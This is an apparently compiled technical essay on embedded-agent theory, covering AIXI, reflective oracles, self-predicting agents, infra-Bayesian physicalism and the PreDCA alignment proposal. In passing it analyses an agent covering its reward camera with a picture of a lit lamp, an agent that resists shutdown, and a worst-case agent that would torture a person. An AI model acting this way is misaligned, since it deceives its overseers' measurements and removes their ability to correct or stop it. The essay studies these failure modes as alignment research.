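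At each step $t$, AIXI sends an action $a_t$ to its environment and receives a percept $e_t$, which includes a reward $r_t$. If $m$ is the last step it cares about, it chooses

$$a_t^{*}=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{e_{t+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}(r_t+\cdots+r_m)\;\xi(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})$$

The sums run over the percepts AIXI might receive, and each maximization picks the best action given what AIXI has seen by then. The last term, $\xi$, is the weight defined earlier for a dualist agent. It takes the actions, which appear to the right of the double bar, as input and doesn't assign them probabilities.

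Suppose the lamp AI is an AIXI agent with a single step, and a camera gives it a reward of 1 if the lamp is on. The 10-bit program prints the bit it reads. The 12-bit program, with the blown fuse, always prints a 0. AIXI runs each program on both inputs and calculates an expected reward of 0.8 for writing a 1 and 0 for writing a 0. It needs no rule for finding or changing the action, because each program takes the action as input instead of modeling the agent.

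*From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that AIXI is incomputable, while all the environments it considers are computable. AIXI therefore can't consider itself as part of an environment, or consider an environment that contains another AIXI.

### The anvil problem

AIXI also has no hypothesis in which something destroys its hardware and it stops choosing actions. Researchers call this the anvil problem, after an AI that drops an anvil on its own head to see what happens. AIXI can consider a program that prints blank percepts and zero rewards after the anvil falls, or one that stops printing altogether. But in these hypotheses the anvil changes only what AIXI receives, not how it chooses. AIXI also has little evidence to learn from, because no agent has a record of what followed its own destruction.

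Damage that the agent survives causes a different problem. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation can flip bits and make the robot misbehave. Suppose cleaning a room earns 1, giving the wrong command there earns −10, and staying out earns 0. If radiation substitutes the wrong command on 30% of visits, a visit is worth 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3 on average.

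If the robot's memory records the commands its motors received, AIXI will learn that the wrong command leads to a loss of 10. It will then plan to go in and give the right command, which it values at 1, and it will make the same plan after every accident. AIXI plans its actions and doesn't predict them, so it doesn't learn from past mistakes how it will behave next time.

Wyeth and Hutter's "hardened AIXI" addresses this by recalculating at every step which actions the agent would have chosen in the past. An accident then looks to the agent like a correct command with a bad result, so it can learn to attribute the result to the room. Fox's entry *Anvil Problem* similarly suggests that carefully redefining what AIXI does after actions it would not have chosen may solve the problem in practice. Such repairs depend on the agent surviving long enough to learn.

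Some of the standard examples against AIXI are weaker. In one by Nate Soares, a box of prizes destroys itself if it detects too much heat from the agent's computing. Wyeth replies that an approximation of AIXI that controls its own computations would learn how they relate to heat, as it would learn any other regularity. In Wyeth's improved version of the example, the heat makes the agent take actions it didn't intend.

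Connecting AIXI's output to its own code isn't enough to make it an embedded agent. The discussion around *Failures of an embodied AIXI* covers the case of AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limits on running time and program length. Once connected, the agent would no longer be AIXItl, at least after the first step. One participant expected it to perform very poorly because it would start without a good model of self-modification and would probably replace itself with something useless.

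### An agent that the environment computes

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, move the agent into its environment in two stages. In the first stage, the environment stores the agent's code and memory. At each step the agent proposes its next program, and the environment determines which program it gets. The environment can read and write anything in the agent's memory, so the agent no longer needs separate channels for actions and observations. In the second stage, the environment also runs the agent, so no computation happens outside the environment.

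Let $\pi_t$ be the contents of the agent's memory at step $t$, and let $\rho$ be a model of the environment. The value of a history is then

$$V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

where $u$ is the utility function and $\gamma_t$ is the importance of step $t$. The formula contains no maximization, because the environment's laws determine how the memory develops. The only choice is the initial program, $\pi_1$, which the programmers select to make the value as high as possible, within a limit on its length.

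In Orseau and Ring's example, the agent is a square of cells in the Game of Life. Its utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern, its "heart", survives, and moving patterns from outside can destroy the heart. Suppose three steps count equally. If a program that sits still has a 90% chance of keeping its heart at each step, its value is (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729)/3, or about 0.81. If a program that dodges has a 98% chance at each step, its value is about 0.96, so the programmers choose the program that dodges. An anvil is no special problem for this theory, because it is one more thing that can destroy the heart.

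The goal can also concern the world. After the first step, $\pi_t$ is only the part of the environment that the utility function scores, and that part can be the whole environment. Orseau and Ring mention a utility function that counts the live cells in the whole environment. A designer could score the lamp in the same way, given a rule for recognizing it.

The theory links a choice to the world, but only at launch. $\rho$ takes the initial program as given, just as AIXI's hypotheses take each action as given, so the theory leaves room for an outside choice only at the first step instead of at every step. Programmers can use the formula to decide which agent to install, but it doesn't give the installed agent a way to judge an action it won't take. Orseau and Ring compare whole agents by their results and leave open whether the best one reasons about itself.

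Leake's one-shot AI is in a similar position to the programmers, because its action may be the code of a successor. It could use the formula to compare successors if it knew where somebody would install them, but for that it would again need to know the location of its output. The programmers are also part of the environment, as Orseau and Ring acknowledge, so their choice follows from its laws too. The theory leaves open where the agent ends and the environment begins. Wyeth and Hutter think it captures all the problems of embedded agency, but doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful.

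### Conditioning on an action or a plan

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, keep separate actions and percepts but add a hidden state $s$ that can influence both. The agent's model $\mu$ also assigns a probability above zero to each of its own possible actions. For a history $h$, an action $a$ and a plan $\pi$ covering this action and all later ones, they give three ways to predict the next percept $e$:

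$$\begin{aligned}
\text{action-evidential:}\quad & \sum_s \mu(s\mid h,a)\,\mu(e\mid s,h,a)\\
\text{policy-evidential:}\quad & \sum_s \mu(s\mid h,\pi)\,\mu(e\mid s,h,\pi)\\
\text{causal:}\quad & \sum_s \mu(s\mid h)\,\mu(e\mid s,h,a)
\end{aligned}$$

The action-evidential rule treats the next action as evidence about the hidden state. The policy-evidential rule also treats the agent's plans for later actions as evidence, including plans for situations that may never arise. The causal rule treats the action as an intervention, so the action provides no evidence about the hidden state.

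All three give different values in a small example about a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. An agent has a 50% chance of being infected. It can pay a doctor 4 for a guaranteed cure, or skip the doctor and lose 10 if it is infected. If it skips the doctor, it always meets a kitten if healthy and meets one 20% of the time if infected. Petting the kitten is worth 1. In the model, infected agents pet kittens 80% of the time and healthy ones 20% of the time.

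An agent that stays away is infected and meets no kitten with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, which contributes −4 to its expected score. It meets a kitten with probability 0.6, and in that case its chance of being infected is 0.1/0.6, or 1/6.

Under the causal rule, the chance of infection stays at 1/6 whatever the agent does next, so the agent pets the kitten and expects 1 − 10/6 = −0.67. Staying away is worth −4 − 0.6 × 0.67 = −4.4. Under the action-evidential rule, leaving the kitten alone is evidence of health and lowers the chance of infection to 1/21. The expected loss after meeting a kitten is then 0.48, so staying away is worth about −4.29.

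Under the policy-evidential rule, the plan to leave any kitten alone counts as evidence about infection before the agent has met one. In the model, the agent's second move has even odds when there is no kitten. An infected agent acts as planned with probability 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.44, and a healthy one with probability 0.8. Given the plan, the chance of infection falls from 50% to 0.44/1.24, or about 35%, and staying away is worth about −3.55.

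| Rule | With a kitten | Value of staying away | Value of the doctor | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Pets it | −4.40 | −4 | Doctor |
| Action-evidential | Leaves it alone | −4.29 | −4 | Doctor |
| Policy-evidential | Leaves it alone | −3.55 | −4 | Stays away |

The policy-evidential agent's reasoning leads it to forgo a worthwhile treatment. Everitt and colleagues judge decision theories by how much utility their agents obtain. The evidential rules fail this standard in the parasite cases and the causal rule fails it in Newcomb's problem, so Everitt and colleagues accept neither as the final answer.

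An agent could predict everything it will ever see, including its own actions, and still not know what an intervention would do. A modeller can move the uncertainty about the parasite out of the hidden state and treat it as ordinary randomness in the environment. The new model assigns the same probability to every sequence of actions and percepts, so no observation could distinguish it from the old one. Yet the causal rule now gives the same answers as the action-evidential rule, because with only one hidden state, the action can't be evidence about which state holds. Everitt and colleagues know of no general principle for deciding which uncertainty belongs in the hidden state.

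### Programs that print the actions too

The simplest way to put AIXI's actions inside its hypotheses is to have the programs print them along with the percepts. Wyeth and Hutter study such an agent under the name joint AIXI. To predict a percept, it conditions on the action:

$$\xi_U(e_t\mid h,a_t)=\frac{\xi_U(h,a_t,e_t)}{\xi_U(h,a_t)}$$

where $\xi_U$ is the weight of all the programs that print a given history. Considering an action therefore raises the weight of the programs that predicted it. In the lamp example, joint AIXI would take the shortcut of comparing the universes as they stand, and so overrate writing a 1.

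Wyeth and Hutter ask whether such an agent would at least learn how its environment responds. They consider a very simple environment in which the agent writes a bit and receives the same bit as its reward. They prove that for some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's predictor assigns to the whole sequence of correct rewards falls to zero. This can happen if the predictor keeps giving the correct reward a probability of, say, 0.9, since a hundred such factors multiply to about 0.00003. The corresponding probability in AIXI's own mixture never falls below a fixed positive number, because one of the programs in the mixture copies the action as the reward.

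The theorem concerns a worst case in which an adversary chooses the actions using the predictor's forecasts. No program can generate such a sequence, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever produce one. They also show that the predictor eventually learns any deterministic environment, whatever the actions, if its probabilities for the next symbol are rescaled to add up to 1. Without rescaling, the probabilities can add up to less than 1 because some programs stop printing. Whether this result extends to environments with randomness is an open problem.

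### Reflective oracles

Joint AIXI's actions are hard to predict because Joint AIXI, like AIXI, is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses. A reflective oracle removes this mismatch. It is an imaginary device that programs can query about other programs, including those that use the same oracle. A query specifies a program and a probability $p$, and the oracle answers whether that program prints a 1 with probability above $p$.

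A reflective oracle can answer consistently even about a program that does the opposite of what the oracle predicts, because the oracle may answer at random when the true probability equals $p$. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program will print a 1 with a probability above one half, then does the opposite. If the oracle always answers yes, the program never prints a 1, and if it always answers no, the program always prints a 1, so either answer is wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program prints a 1 half the time. The true probability then equals $p$, which is one half here, so the random answers are consistent.

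Agents with access to such an oracle can consider environments that contain agents like themselves. Researchers at MIRI used this to build a reflective version of AIXI, which Wyeth and Hutter consider an excellent approach to embeddedness. One reason is that some reflective oracles are limit computable, meaning that a program can keep revising its answers until they settle on the right ones. A program can therefore approximate reflective AIXI, improving its choice for as long as it runs. But the theory still assumes unlimited computing power, so its implications for an agent that improves itself are unclear.

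Kusum (2026) shows in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that a reflective predictor avoids the failure in the copying environment. Kusum considers rules that cover only part of a sequence, such as "every even bit repeats the bit before it", and allows the other bits to arise in any way. The proof compares the predictor with a hypothesis that follows the rule where it applies and uses the predictor's own forecasts everywhere else. With a reflective oracle, the predictor already takes that hypothesis into account, so the hypothesis can outperform the predictor only by a limited amount.

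The result also covers rules that give a range of probabilities. If the rule's description and a fixed constant come to 100 bits, the expected number of forecasts that miss the permitted range by more than 0.1 is at most

$$\frac{100\ln 2}{2\times 0.1^2}\approx 3{,}466$$

even over an endless sequence. An agent's actions can be the unrestricted bits, so the predictor will learn how the environment responds to them however the agent chooses. This includes computable environments with randomness, a case that remains open for the ordinary predictor. But Kusum's theorem is about forecasts along the history that actually occurs. It gives no guarantee about what would follow an action the agent never takes.

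### An agent that predicts its later choices

Wyeth combines a reflective predictor $\xi$ with an evidential rule, and calls the result self-reflective AIXI. With $h$ as the history so far, the agent chooses

$$a_t^{*}=\arg\max_{a}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[\gamma_t r_t+\gamma_{t+1}r_{t+1}+\cdots\;\big|\;h,a\big]$$

AIXI's formula maximizes over all future actions, while this one maximizes only over the next action. The agent predicts its later actions along with everything else.

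A learner that predicts its own actions solves the robot's problem without a special repair. After enough accidents, the robot predicts that it will give the wrong command on 30% of visits, so it values going in at −2.3 and stays out. Wyeth argues that if every action always has some minimum chance of occurring, the agent's estimates converge to the true values. Among other conditions, this requires that the environment and the interference be computable given access to the oracle.

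The same self-prediction can make an agent too cautious. In an example that Wyeth credits to Diffractor, an agent wants to reach another island and is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose reaching the island is worth 1, staying put 0 and drowning −10. If the agent thinks it will swim with probability $p$, jumping in has expected value $p-10(1-p)$, which is positive only when $p$ is above 10/11, or about 91%. An agent that gives itself only an 80% chance of swimming stays on the shore and never finds out that it would have swum.

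AIXI would jump in, because it plans to swim and assumes it will. But an agent that always assumes this can't learn about the radiation. Wyeth sees an inherent trade-off here and tried to prove that an agent that trusts itself enough would act almost optimally. He has since marked the theorem as broken, because the agent may underestimate the value of actions it doesn't take.

The agent doesn't necessarily need a single distribution over actions and percepts. *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, by Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, defines Self-AIXI, an agent that keeps separate beliefs about its environment and its own policy. Wyeth argues that, with reflective oracles, these beliefs match a joint distribution up to a constant factor. Self-AIXI can approximately learn that it is embedded, while self-reflective AIXI can learn that it isn't embedded.

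### Agents that expect others to resemble them

Meulemans and colleagues develop a broader theory of self-predicting agents, focusing on worlds that contain several of them. They assume that the agent's hypotheses include the true universe, a condition called a grain of truth. The agent's predictions then converge to the true probabilities, even while other agents are learning and changing. They build on earlier work with reflective oracles to construct agents that meet this condition and whose hypotheses include every computable universe.

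A preference for simple universes also leads these agents to expect others to resemble them. Suppose each agent takes 1,000 bits of code to describe. Describing two unrelated agents takes about 2,000 bits, but describing two copies of one agent takes little more than 1,000, so the prior gives a universe with two copies nearly $2^{1000}$ times as much weight. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under such a prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

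An agent can therefore treat its own choice as evidence of what similar agents will do. In the dilemma of the two identical reasoners, with payoffs of up to $1,001,000, it cooperates if it thinks the other's choice is more than 50.05% likely to match its own. This reasoning follows evidential decision theory, which Meulemans and colleagues defend as the rational approach for embedded agents. They also think their agents are a good model for current AI systems built on foundation models, which also predict both actions and percepts.

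Their main theorem about behaviour is that such agents converge to an approximate *subjective embedded equilibrium*, where each agent's policy is nearly the best by its own beliefs about the universe, including how its actions correlate with those of others. Those beliefs can still be wrong about actions that nobody takes. Like the agent on the shore, an agent could avoid a good action for ever because it wrongly expects a disaster.

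*From AGI to ASI* credits this theory with addressing both of AIXI's limitations: it leaves itself out of its own hypotheses, and it cannot consider other agents of its kind. That is fair as far as prediction goes, but someone who wants the lamp on also needs to know what these agents are trying to achieve.

### Rewards and lamps

An agent can predict its own actions perfectly and still have a goal that depends only on its rewards. Of the theories here, only Orseau and Ring's lets the utility function score the environment directly.

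| Theory | What the hypotheses describe | How a different action enters | What the goal scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Percepts for given actions | As an input | Rewards |
| Orseau and Ring | Memory that the environment computes | Only through the initial program | Any part of the environment |
| Everitt and colleagues | Hidden state, actions and percepts | By conditioning or intervention | Percepts |
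| Wyeth and Hutter's joint AIXI | Actions and percepts | By conditioning | Rewards |
| Wyeth's self-reflective AIXI | Actions and percepts | By conditioning, one step at a time | Rewards |
| Meulemans and colleagues | Actions and percepts in universes that contain the agent | By conditioning | Rewards |

If a camera sets the reward, self-reflective AIXI has the same reason as any other reward maximizer to tape a picture of a lit lamp over the lens. Knowing itself more accurately would only help it predict whether it will succeed.

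A designer can't just replace the reward with the function $V$, which checks whether the lamp is on in a given universe. The programs in joint AIXI's hypotheses print actions and percepts, so $V$ has no universe to check. A program might print the right camera images without representing a lamp. Two universes can also produce the same history when the lamp is on in one but off in the other, where the camera is facing a picture of a lit lamp.

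QACI's candidate universes have the opposite gap, because they contain the lamp but don't mark the AI's action. To combine the two kinds of hypothesis, a designer would have to connect the action symbol in the history to a particular register in the universe. This brings back the problem of finding the action. The learning theorems also describe what happens over an unlimited number of steps, but a one-shot AI has only one step.

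### Goals as predictions about oneself

A 2026 proposal reverses the usual order and derives an agent's goals from its predictions. In it, an embedded agent divides the world into itself, the external world, and the dynamics that connect them, including its observations and actions. The agent's beliefs include a model of itself and its relation to the rest of the world. The proposal defines the agent's goals as the events that are probable in this model only if the agent acts to make them happen.

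If the lamp AI expects to write a 1, it gives the lamp a 0.8 probability of being lit. That probability would be only 0.04 if it wrote a 0, so lighting the lamp counts as one of its goals. This goal is about the lamp itself rather than a reward, and the model that includes the lamp also includes the AI's action. This is an advantage over theories in which the agent predicts its actions but its goal is a separate reward.

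But this definition counts too many things as goals. The relay also clicks when the AI writes a 1 and stays silent when it writes a 0, so the click is probable only if the AI acts. The click, which the designer doesn't care about, would then count as a goal just as the light does.

The definition has a bigger problem if the AI expects to write a 0. The lamp then has a 0.96 probability of being dark, which would fall to 0.2 if the AI wrote a 1, so darkness becomes one of the AI's goals. By this standard the AI isn't making a mistake, because its goal comes from the choice it already expects to make. A designer who wants the lamp on would first have to make the AI expect to turn it on. The definition also depends on how probable the event would be if the AI acted differently, so it needs an account of the action the AI expects not to take.

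## Can a goal refer to the AI's program instead of a physical place?

The lamp AI's designers may not know which register will hold its output, but they have its source code. They could write a goal that refers to whatever this program returns, and use a theory to work out which parts of the world depend on that output. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, by Kosoy and Appel (who also writes as Diffractor), offers such a theory. Each of its hypotheses describes both what programs return and what the physical world is like. A construction called the bridge transform then derives which programs the world is running.

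### Why one probability distribution isn't enough

An infra-Bayesian agent holds a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and judges each action by the distribution that makes it turn out worst. If the distributions put the probability that the lamp is lit anywhere from 0.6 to 0.9, the agent plans on 0.6. Kosoy explains in the AXRP podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) that the approach is meant for learners that can't assume the true environment is among their hypotheses. An embedded agent is always in this position, because it can't hold a full description of a world larger than itself. nLab's reference entry *infra-Bayesianism* places the approach within imprecise probability, which works with sets of distributions.

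Physicalism also needs these sets because a program's output is a mathematical fact, and an agent that is certain of that fact can't meaningfully ask whether the world depends on it. If the agent is certain that 2 + 2 is 4, every world it considers is consistent with that answer and no other, so every world seems to be computing the sum.

An AI that is certain of its own action also can't compare actions correctly. The theory minimizes a loss, which for the lamp AI could be 1 if the lamp is off at noon and 0 if it is on. Suppose the AI has a single probability distribution and is certain it will return a 1. If it considers only the cases where it returns a 0, no cases are left, so the expected loss is 0 and returning a 0 looks perfect. Kosoy and Appel therefore leave the AI's output completely open and don't assign a probability to either bit.

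### One bit and one lamp

Suppose the AI's program returns 0 or 1, and the entire physical world is a lamp that is either on or off. A simple hypothesis lists the possible combinations of output and lamp state. The *wired* hypothesis allows only 1 with the lamp on and 0 with the lamp off. The *unwired* hypothesis allows all four combinations.

We can test whether the world runs the program by checking which outputs are compatible with a given state of the lamp. If only one is, we can infer the output from the physical state, and the world counts as running the program.

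| Hypothesis | Lamp | Possible outputs | Does the world run the program? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wired | on | 1 | Yes, and it returns 1 |
| Wired | off | 0 | Yes, and it returns 0 |
| Unwired | on | 0 or 1 | Possibly not |
| Unwired | off | 0 or 1 | Possibly not |

In symbols, let $y$ be the output, $x$ the physical state, and $\alpha$ a set of outputs that the physical world doesn't distinguish. If $P$ is the list of possible combinations, the bridge transform allows

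$$(y,\alpha,x)\quad\text{when } y\in\alpha\text{ and }(y',x)\in P\text{ for every }y'\in\alpha$$

With the wired lamp on, $\alpha$ can only be $\{1\}$. With the unwired lamp, $\alpha$ can be $\{0,1\}$, which would mean the program isn't running, but $\{0\}$ and $\{1\}$ also satisfy the rule. The bridge transform can therefore establish that a program is running, but not that it isn't.

To judge an action, the agent fixes the program's output and keeps only the combinations that match that output. Under the wired hypothesis, the lamp is on in the remaining world if the output is 1 and off if it is 0. Under the unwired hypothesis, the lamp could be on or off with either output, so both actions have the same worst case.

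The method also works when the connection is unreliable. With the fuse and wall switch from before, the lamp is on with probability 0.8 if the program returns a 1 and 0.04 if it returns a 0. The two distributions overlap by 0.04 for "on" and 0.2 for "off". Kosoy and Appel prove that the total overlap, 0.24, is the highest probability the hypothesis allows for the program not running. If the physical state also includes the relay, which closes exactly when the output is 1, the overlap disappears and the program is certainly running. Describing the world in more detail can thus reveal more of the computations running in it.

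The agent has to apply the transform to each hypothesis separately. Suppose it thinks the lamp's wiring is equally likely to be normal or reversed. The program runs in both cases, but someone who sees only the lamp can't tell which bit it returned. If the agent merged the two hypotheses before applying the transform, it would lose the connection between the bit and the lamp that each hypothesis contains.

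This procedure doesn't mention a register, but it still relies on the hypotheses to supply the worlds for the untaken output. Suppose the AI returns a 1 and the lamp lights. This fits the wired hypothesis, and it also fits a *stuck* hypothesis in which the lamp would have been on either way. If the AI never returns a 0, it can't tell from the lamp which hypothesis is right. The AI might learn about the wiring by other means, but the prior still has to favour hypotheses that treat untaken outputs sensibly. Kosoy and Appel leave the choice of a natural simplicity prior for such hypotheses to future work.

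### A goal about what the world computes

Each hypothesis can describe physics in its own terms, such as atoms or quantum fields, so a goal about lamps can't refer directly to a hypothesis's physical states. A designer could add a translation from each description into lamps, but then a forger could build a universe in which the translation is short. Kosoy and Appel instead define the loss over computations, so it depends on what programs return and on which of those results the physical world reveals.

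For the lamp, the designers would write a program $T$ that computes how the room develops under some theory of physics in which "lamp" has a clear meaning. A lit lamp then counts as real if the world runs the steps of $T$ that lead to it. If the AI returns a 1 and the fuse is sound, the world runs the step from a closed relay to a lit lamp, and if the AI returns a 0, the world runs a different step. The designers don't have to give $T$ an input for the AI's action. Kosoy and Appel describe a version in which the agent influences the outcome only because the steps of $T$ that the world runs depend on what the agent's program returns.

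They work out the details for the Game of Life, where the goal might be to maximize the number of gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid. A region of the grid's history counts as real if it includes all the earlier cells that determine it and the world runs the rules on them. The same method should work for diamonds or lamps if the theory of physics is deterministic, but they don't know how to handle a theory with randomness.

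If a goal depends only on which steps of $T$ the world runs, an accurate simulation of the room with the lamp lit satisfies it as well as the real lit room does, which the designers may not want. A "selfish" agent, whose loss depends only on its own experiences, could also run its own program on a history full of rewards, and those rewards would count as experiences. This is the delusion box with a simulation in place of the false observations. Kosoy and Appel mention a possible loss function that counts only copies in the "baseline reality", but they leave its design for later.

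When there really is a fixed boundary between agent and environment, the theory provably gives a selfish agent the same losses as the usual approach. The proof assumes that the other programs on the agent's computer don't depend on the agent, so it doesn't cover cases where one of them simulates the agent.

### One program with many runs

In this theory, an agent locates itself in the world by looking for runs of its own source code. Let $G$ be its program and $h$ its history of actions and observations so far. The bridge transform determines the histories for which the world runs $G(h)$. A hypothesis may contain zero, one or many copies of the agent.

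Fixing $G(h)$ changes every run with that history. In the example with a backup computer, both machines then write the same bit, so the safety device doesn't cut the power and the comparison is again between 0.8 and 0.04. The monitor that compares the register with the AI's memory causes no trouble either, because the register and the memory both depend on $G$. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) describes such agents as using functional decision theory, and says causal decision theory would be harder to build in because it would require defining "time" or "cause".

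Kosoy and Appel treat false memories differently from updateless decision theory. Suppose somebody starts the AI with a record of actions its program would never have taken. Under updateless decision theory, the AI would choose its output for that input too. Kosoy and Appel fix the output only for histories in which the world ran the AI's earlier steps and those steps produced the actions the AI remembers. They argue that an agent can't learn if it must take responsibility for copies with fake memories. They call this definition tentative, with one result so far to support it. A one-shot AI has no earlier actions to remember, so the definition matters mainly for its successor.

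A hypothesis in which $G$ never runs has little influence on the agent's decision, because nothing in that hypothesis depends on $G$'s output. The agent therefore gives more influence to hypotheses that explain its existence, as people do when they count their own existence as evidence for evolution. Hypotheses with so many copies of $G$ that everything happens whatever $G$ outputs also tend to lose influence.

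The theory partly answers MacAskill's question about what counts as the same program. Part of the economy runs the AI's program only if the economy's state reveals what that program returned, so a far-fetched mapping isn't enough. But whether the state reveals the output depends on the agent's hypothesis. If an agent's hypothesis includes the claim that a program returns 1, the agent will conclude that every world reveals this. Kosoy and Appel suggest this may be less subjective than it looks, because the agent's own brain or computer is part of the world and now contains the fact. They would like to prove that agents of this kind must agree on which programs are running.

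### Why more programs can never be worse

Because the bridge transform never rules out that a program is running, worst-case reasoning has an odd effect. Kosoy illustrates it with an agent that has no memory and can have only two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. The losses below are invented and describe an agent that likes the red room and hates the green one.

| Experiences that the world runs | Intended loss | Loss the agent acts on |
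|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 10 |
| Red only | 0 | 5 |
| Green only | 10 | 10 |
| Both | 5 | 5 |

If the world visibly runs only the red-room experience, the agent can't exclude that the green one is also running somewhere, so it plans for a loss of 5. If the world visibly runs neither, the agent plans for only the green one running, with a loss of 10. It therefore gains nothing by preventing the green-room experience, even though its goal was meant to penalize that experience. In general, the agent acts on the highest intended loss among all the cases that contain the same experiences and possibly others. Kosoy and Appel call the resulting constraint the monotonicity principle, which means that running more programs can never count as worse.

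A closer look at the world may reveal small features that depend on further programs, as the relay did. They accept the principle because they want such discoveries to narrow the range of possibilities, never to add one that the agent had ruled out. Otherwise, an agent that had concluded that a program wasn't running could later have to take that back.

As a result, for a selfish agent, death is the worst possible outcome and another copy of itself is never bad. Kosoy and Appel note that this is a reason not to expect such an agent to let people shut it down. For an agent that cares about the world, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything it cares about, although most people can imagine worlds worse than no world at all.

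*Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* illustrates the objection with an agent that can give a child an ice cream by creating a person and torturing them for a hundred years. The agent assumes the worst about everything it hasn't observed, so it supposes that the insides of quarks already contain countless copies of the same torture and no copies of the ice cream. If each extra copy of an experience matters less than the one before, the ice cream outweighs one more victim, and the agent creates and tortures the person. The agent could avoid this by counting every copy in full, but physicalism relies on the assumption that an experience happening twice is no different from its happening once.

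A reply to the post pointed out that worst-case reasoning leads to the principle only if the agent thinks anything might be running somewhere. Physicalism allows this because it gives the mathematics natural properties as descriptions become finer, but nobody knows whether learning requires those properties. Another commenter suggests changing the pessimism so that the agent expects bad luck to push things towards a random outcome instead of the worst one. For example, on a test with five options per question, random guessing scores 20%, but somebody who deliberately picks wrong answers scores 0, so random interference would improve that person's score.

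Kosoy and Appel considered several responses of their own. People may not be perfect physicalists, or the mathematics may be flawed. An agent can also never be sure that death is the end, so it might expect an afterlife and prefer death to a terrible life. Or perhaps designers should accept the principle. They argued that an AI with a user's goals plus this constraint would usually do nearly what the user wanted. It would go wrong if it had to choose between destroying everything and something still worse. It might also create separate worlds for users who disagree, including one for Alice that contains atrocities against copies of Bob. They warned that they could easily have overlooked other failures.

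### Removing the principle

The 2025 post presents a repair and credits the mathematics to Kosoy. The *conservative bridge transform* starts from the possibilities in which the world runs as little as the hypothesis allows. For the unwired lamp, the result is that the program isn't running. The agent can then act on a loss that is 0 when the world runs only the red-room experience, so it has a reason to prevent the green-room one. A selfish agent's loss can also depend on all of its copies, whereas in the original theory it depended only on the best-off copy.

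The repair also lets the agent count it as bad if the program of a suffering person runs anywhere in the world, including on the agent's own computer. The agent could use rough rules instead of a detailed simulation to estimate how a person would react. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* acknowledges that this caution may interfere with learning, and suggests letting the agent take some risk on a single trusted computer.

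But the conservative transform gives up the behaviour that motivated the principle. Suppose the physical world has only one possible state. If the agent knows nothing about a program's output, the transform implies the program isn't running. If the agent then learns that the program returns a 1, the transform implies it is running, because the one physical state is now consistent with only one output. Learning the output has added a possibility that the agent had excluded. Kosoy still thinks the old principle contains some truth about learning, since an agent can discover that a program is running but can't confidently discover that it isn't.

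According to the post, the monotonicity problem is solved and the biggest remaining gap is the lack of a theory of learning. Nobody had yet proved a regret bound for physicalist agents, meaning a limit on how much worse an agent does than it would with the best policy. The post's goals for further research also include proving that only one bridge transform has all the desirable properties. Without such a proof, designers have to choose between at least two definitions of what the world is running, and the choice can change what the AI does.

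### PreDCA: finding the person behind the AI

Kosoy's alignment proposal PreDCA (precursor detection, classification and assistance) builds on this theory. As Leake describes it, the AI locates itself among the possible worlds, then detects its *precursor*, a highly agentic thing that did a great deal to bring the AI about. In classification, the AI checks that the precursor is the intended user, and in assistance, it works out the user's goals and pursues them.

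The bridge transform suggests how detection could work. The test is to fix the output of a candidate's program at a different value and check whether the world still runs the AI. The designer passes because the AI would not be running if the designer had decided not to launch it. But many other things also pass. Leake mentions evolution and a nearby fly as candidates that the mathematics would have to rule out.

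Kosoy and Appel's measure of intelligence could help, because it compares a program with randomly chosen policies. If one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well as the program by the standards of some goal, the program scores 10 bits. PreDCA uses a related calculation to guess what the goal is. If a candidate follows policy $\pi_0$, a utility function $U$ that takes $K(U)$ bits to describe gets a weight proportional to

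$$\frac{2^{-K(U)}}{\Pr_{\pi}\big[\,U(\pi)\ge U(\pi_0)\,\big]}$$

where $\pi$ is a random policy. A simple goal that the candidate pursues unusually well therefore gets a high weight. Suppose "light the lamp" takes 20 bits to describe and one policy in $2^{30}$ does as well as the candidate. Its weight is $2^{-20}\times 2^{30}=2^{10}$.

One reader worried that the formula would favour the empty goal "do exactly what this person does". If the person's behaviour takes 500 bits to describe and consists of 900 yes-or-no choices, only one random sequence in $2^{900}$ matches it. The empty goal's weight is then $2^{-500}\times 2^{900}=2^{400}$, far more than the lamp goal's. This calculation assumes that every sequence of choices is equally likely. Kosoy and Appel suggest giving simple policies a higher probability, which makes the probability of the person's policy about $2^{-500}$. The empty goal's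 weight then falls to about 1, which is less than the lamp goal's weight if the lamp goal's figures stay roughly the same.

Even with a good formula, people are inconsistent and make mistakes, so the goal that best explains a person's behaviour may not be one they would endorse. QACI instead gives the person time to think and derives the goal from their reply. Kosoy called PreDCA the most promising direction she knew of for solving alignment, but described it as an informal demonstration of what the theory can do. She later renamed it Physicalist Superimitation, and the 2025 post mentions it under that name as a proposed solution to the alignment problem.

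### Programs and bit strings

QACI began as a variation on PreDCA. To help the search find the right person, Leake decided to mark the person's place in the world with a large random file. Leake also kept PreDCA's idea of using the goals of a past user, whom the AI can no longer influence.

| | QACI | PreDCA |
|---|---|---|
| What the mathematics looks for | Bit strings that the world stores | Programs that the world runs |
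| How it finds the person | A question file and a signed reply | The person's role in bringing about the AI |
| What a forger needs | Copies of the strings in an easily read format | A running copy of the AI with a false precursor |
| What remains unproved | That true locations outweigh forged ones | That the precursor is the intended user, and that the AI can learn |

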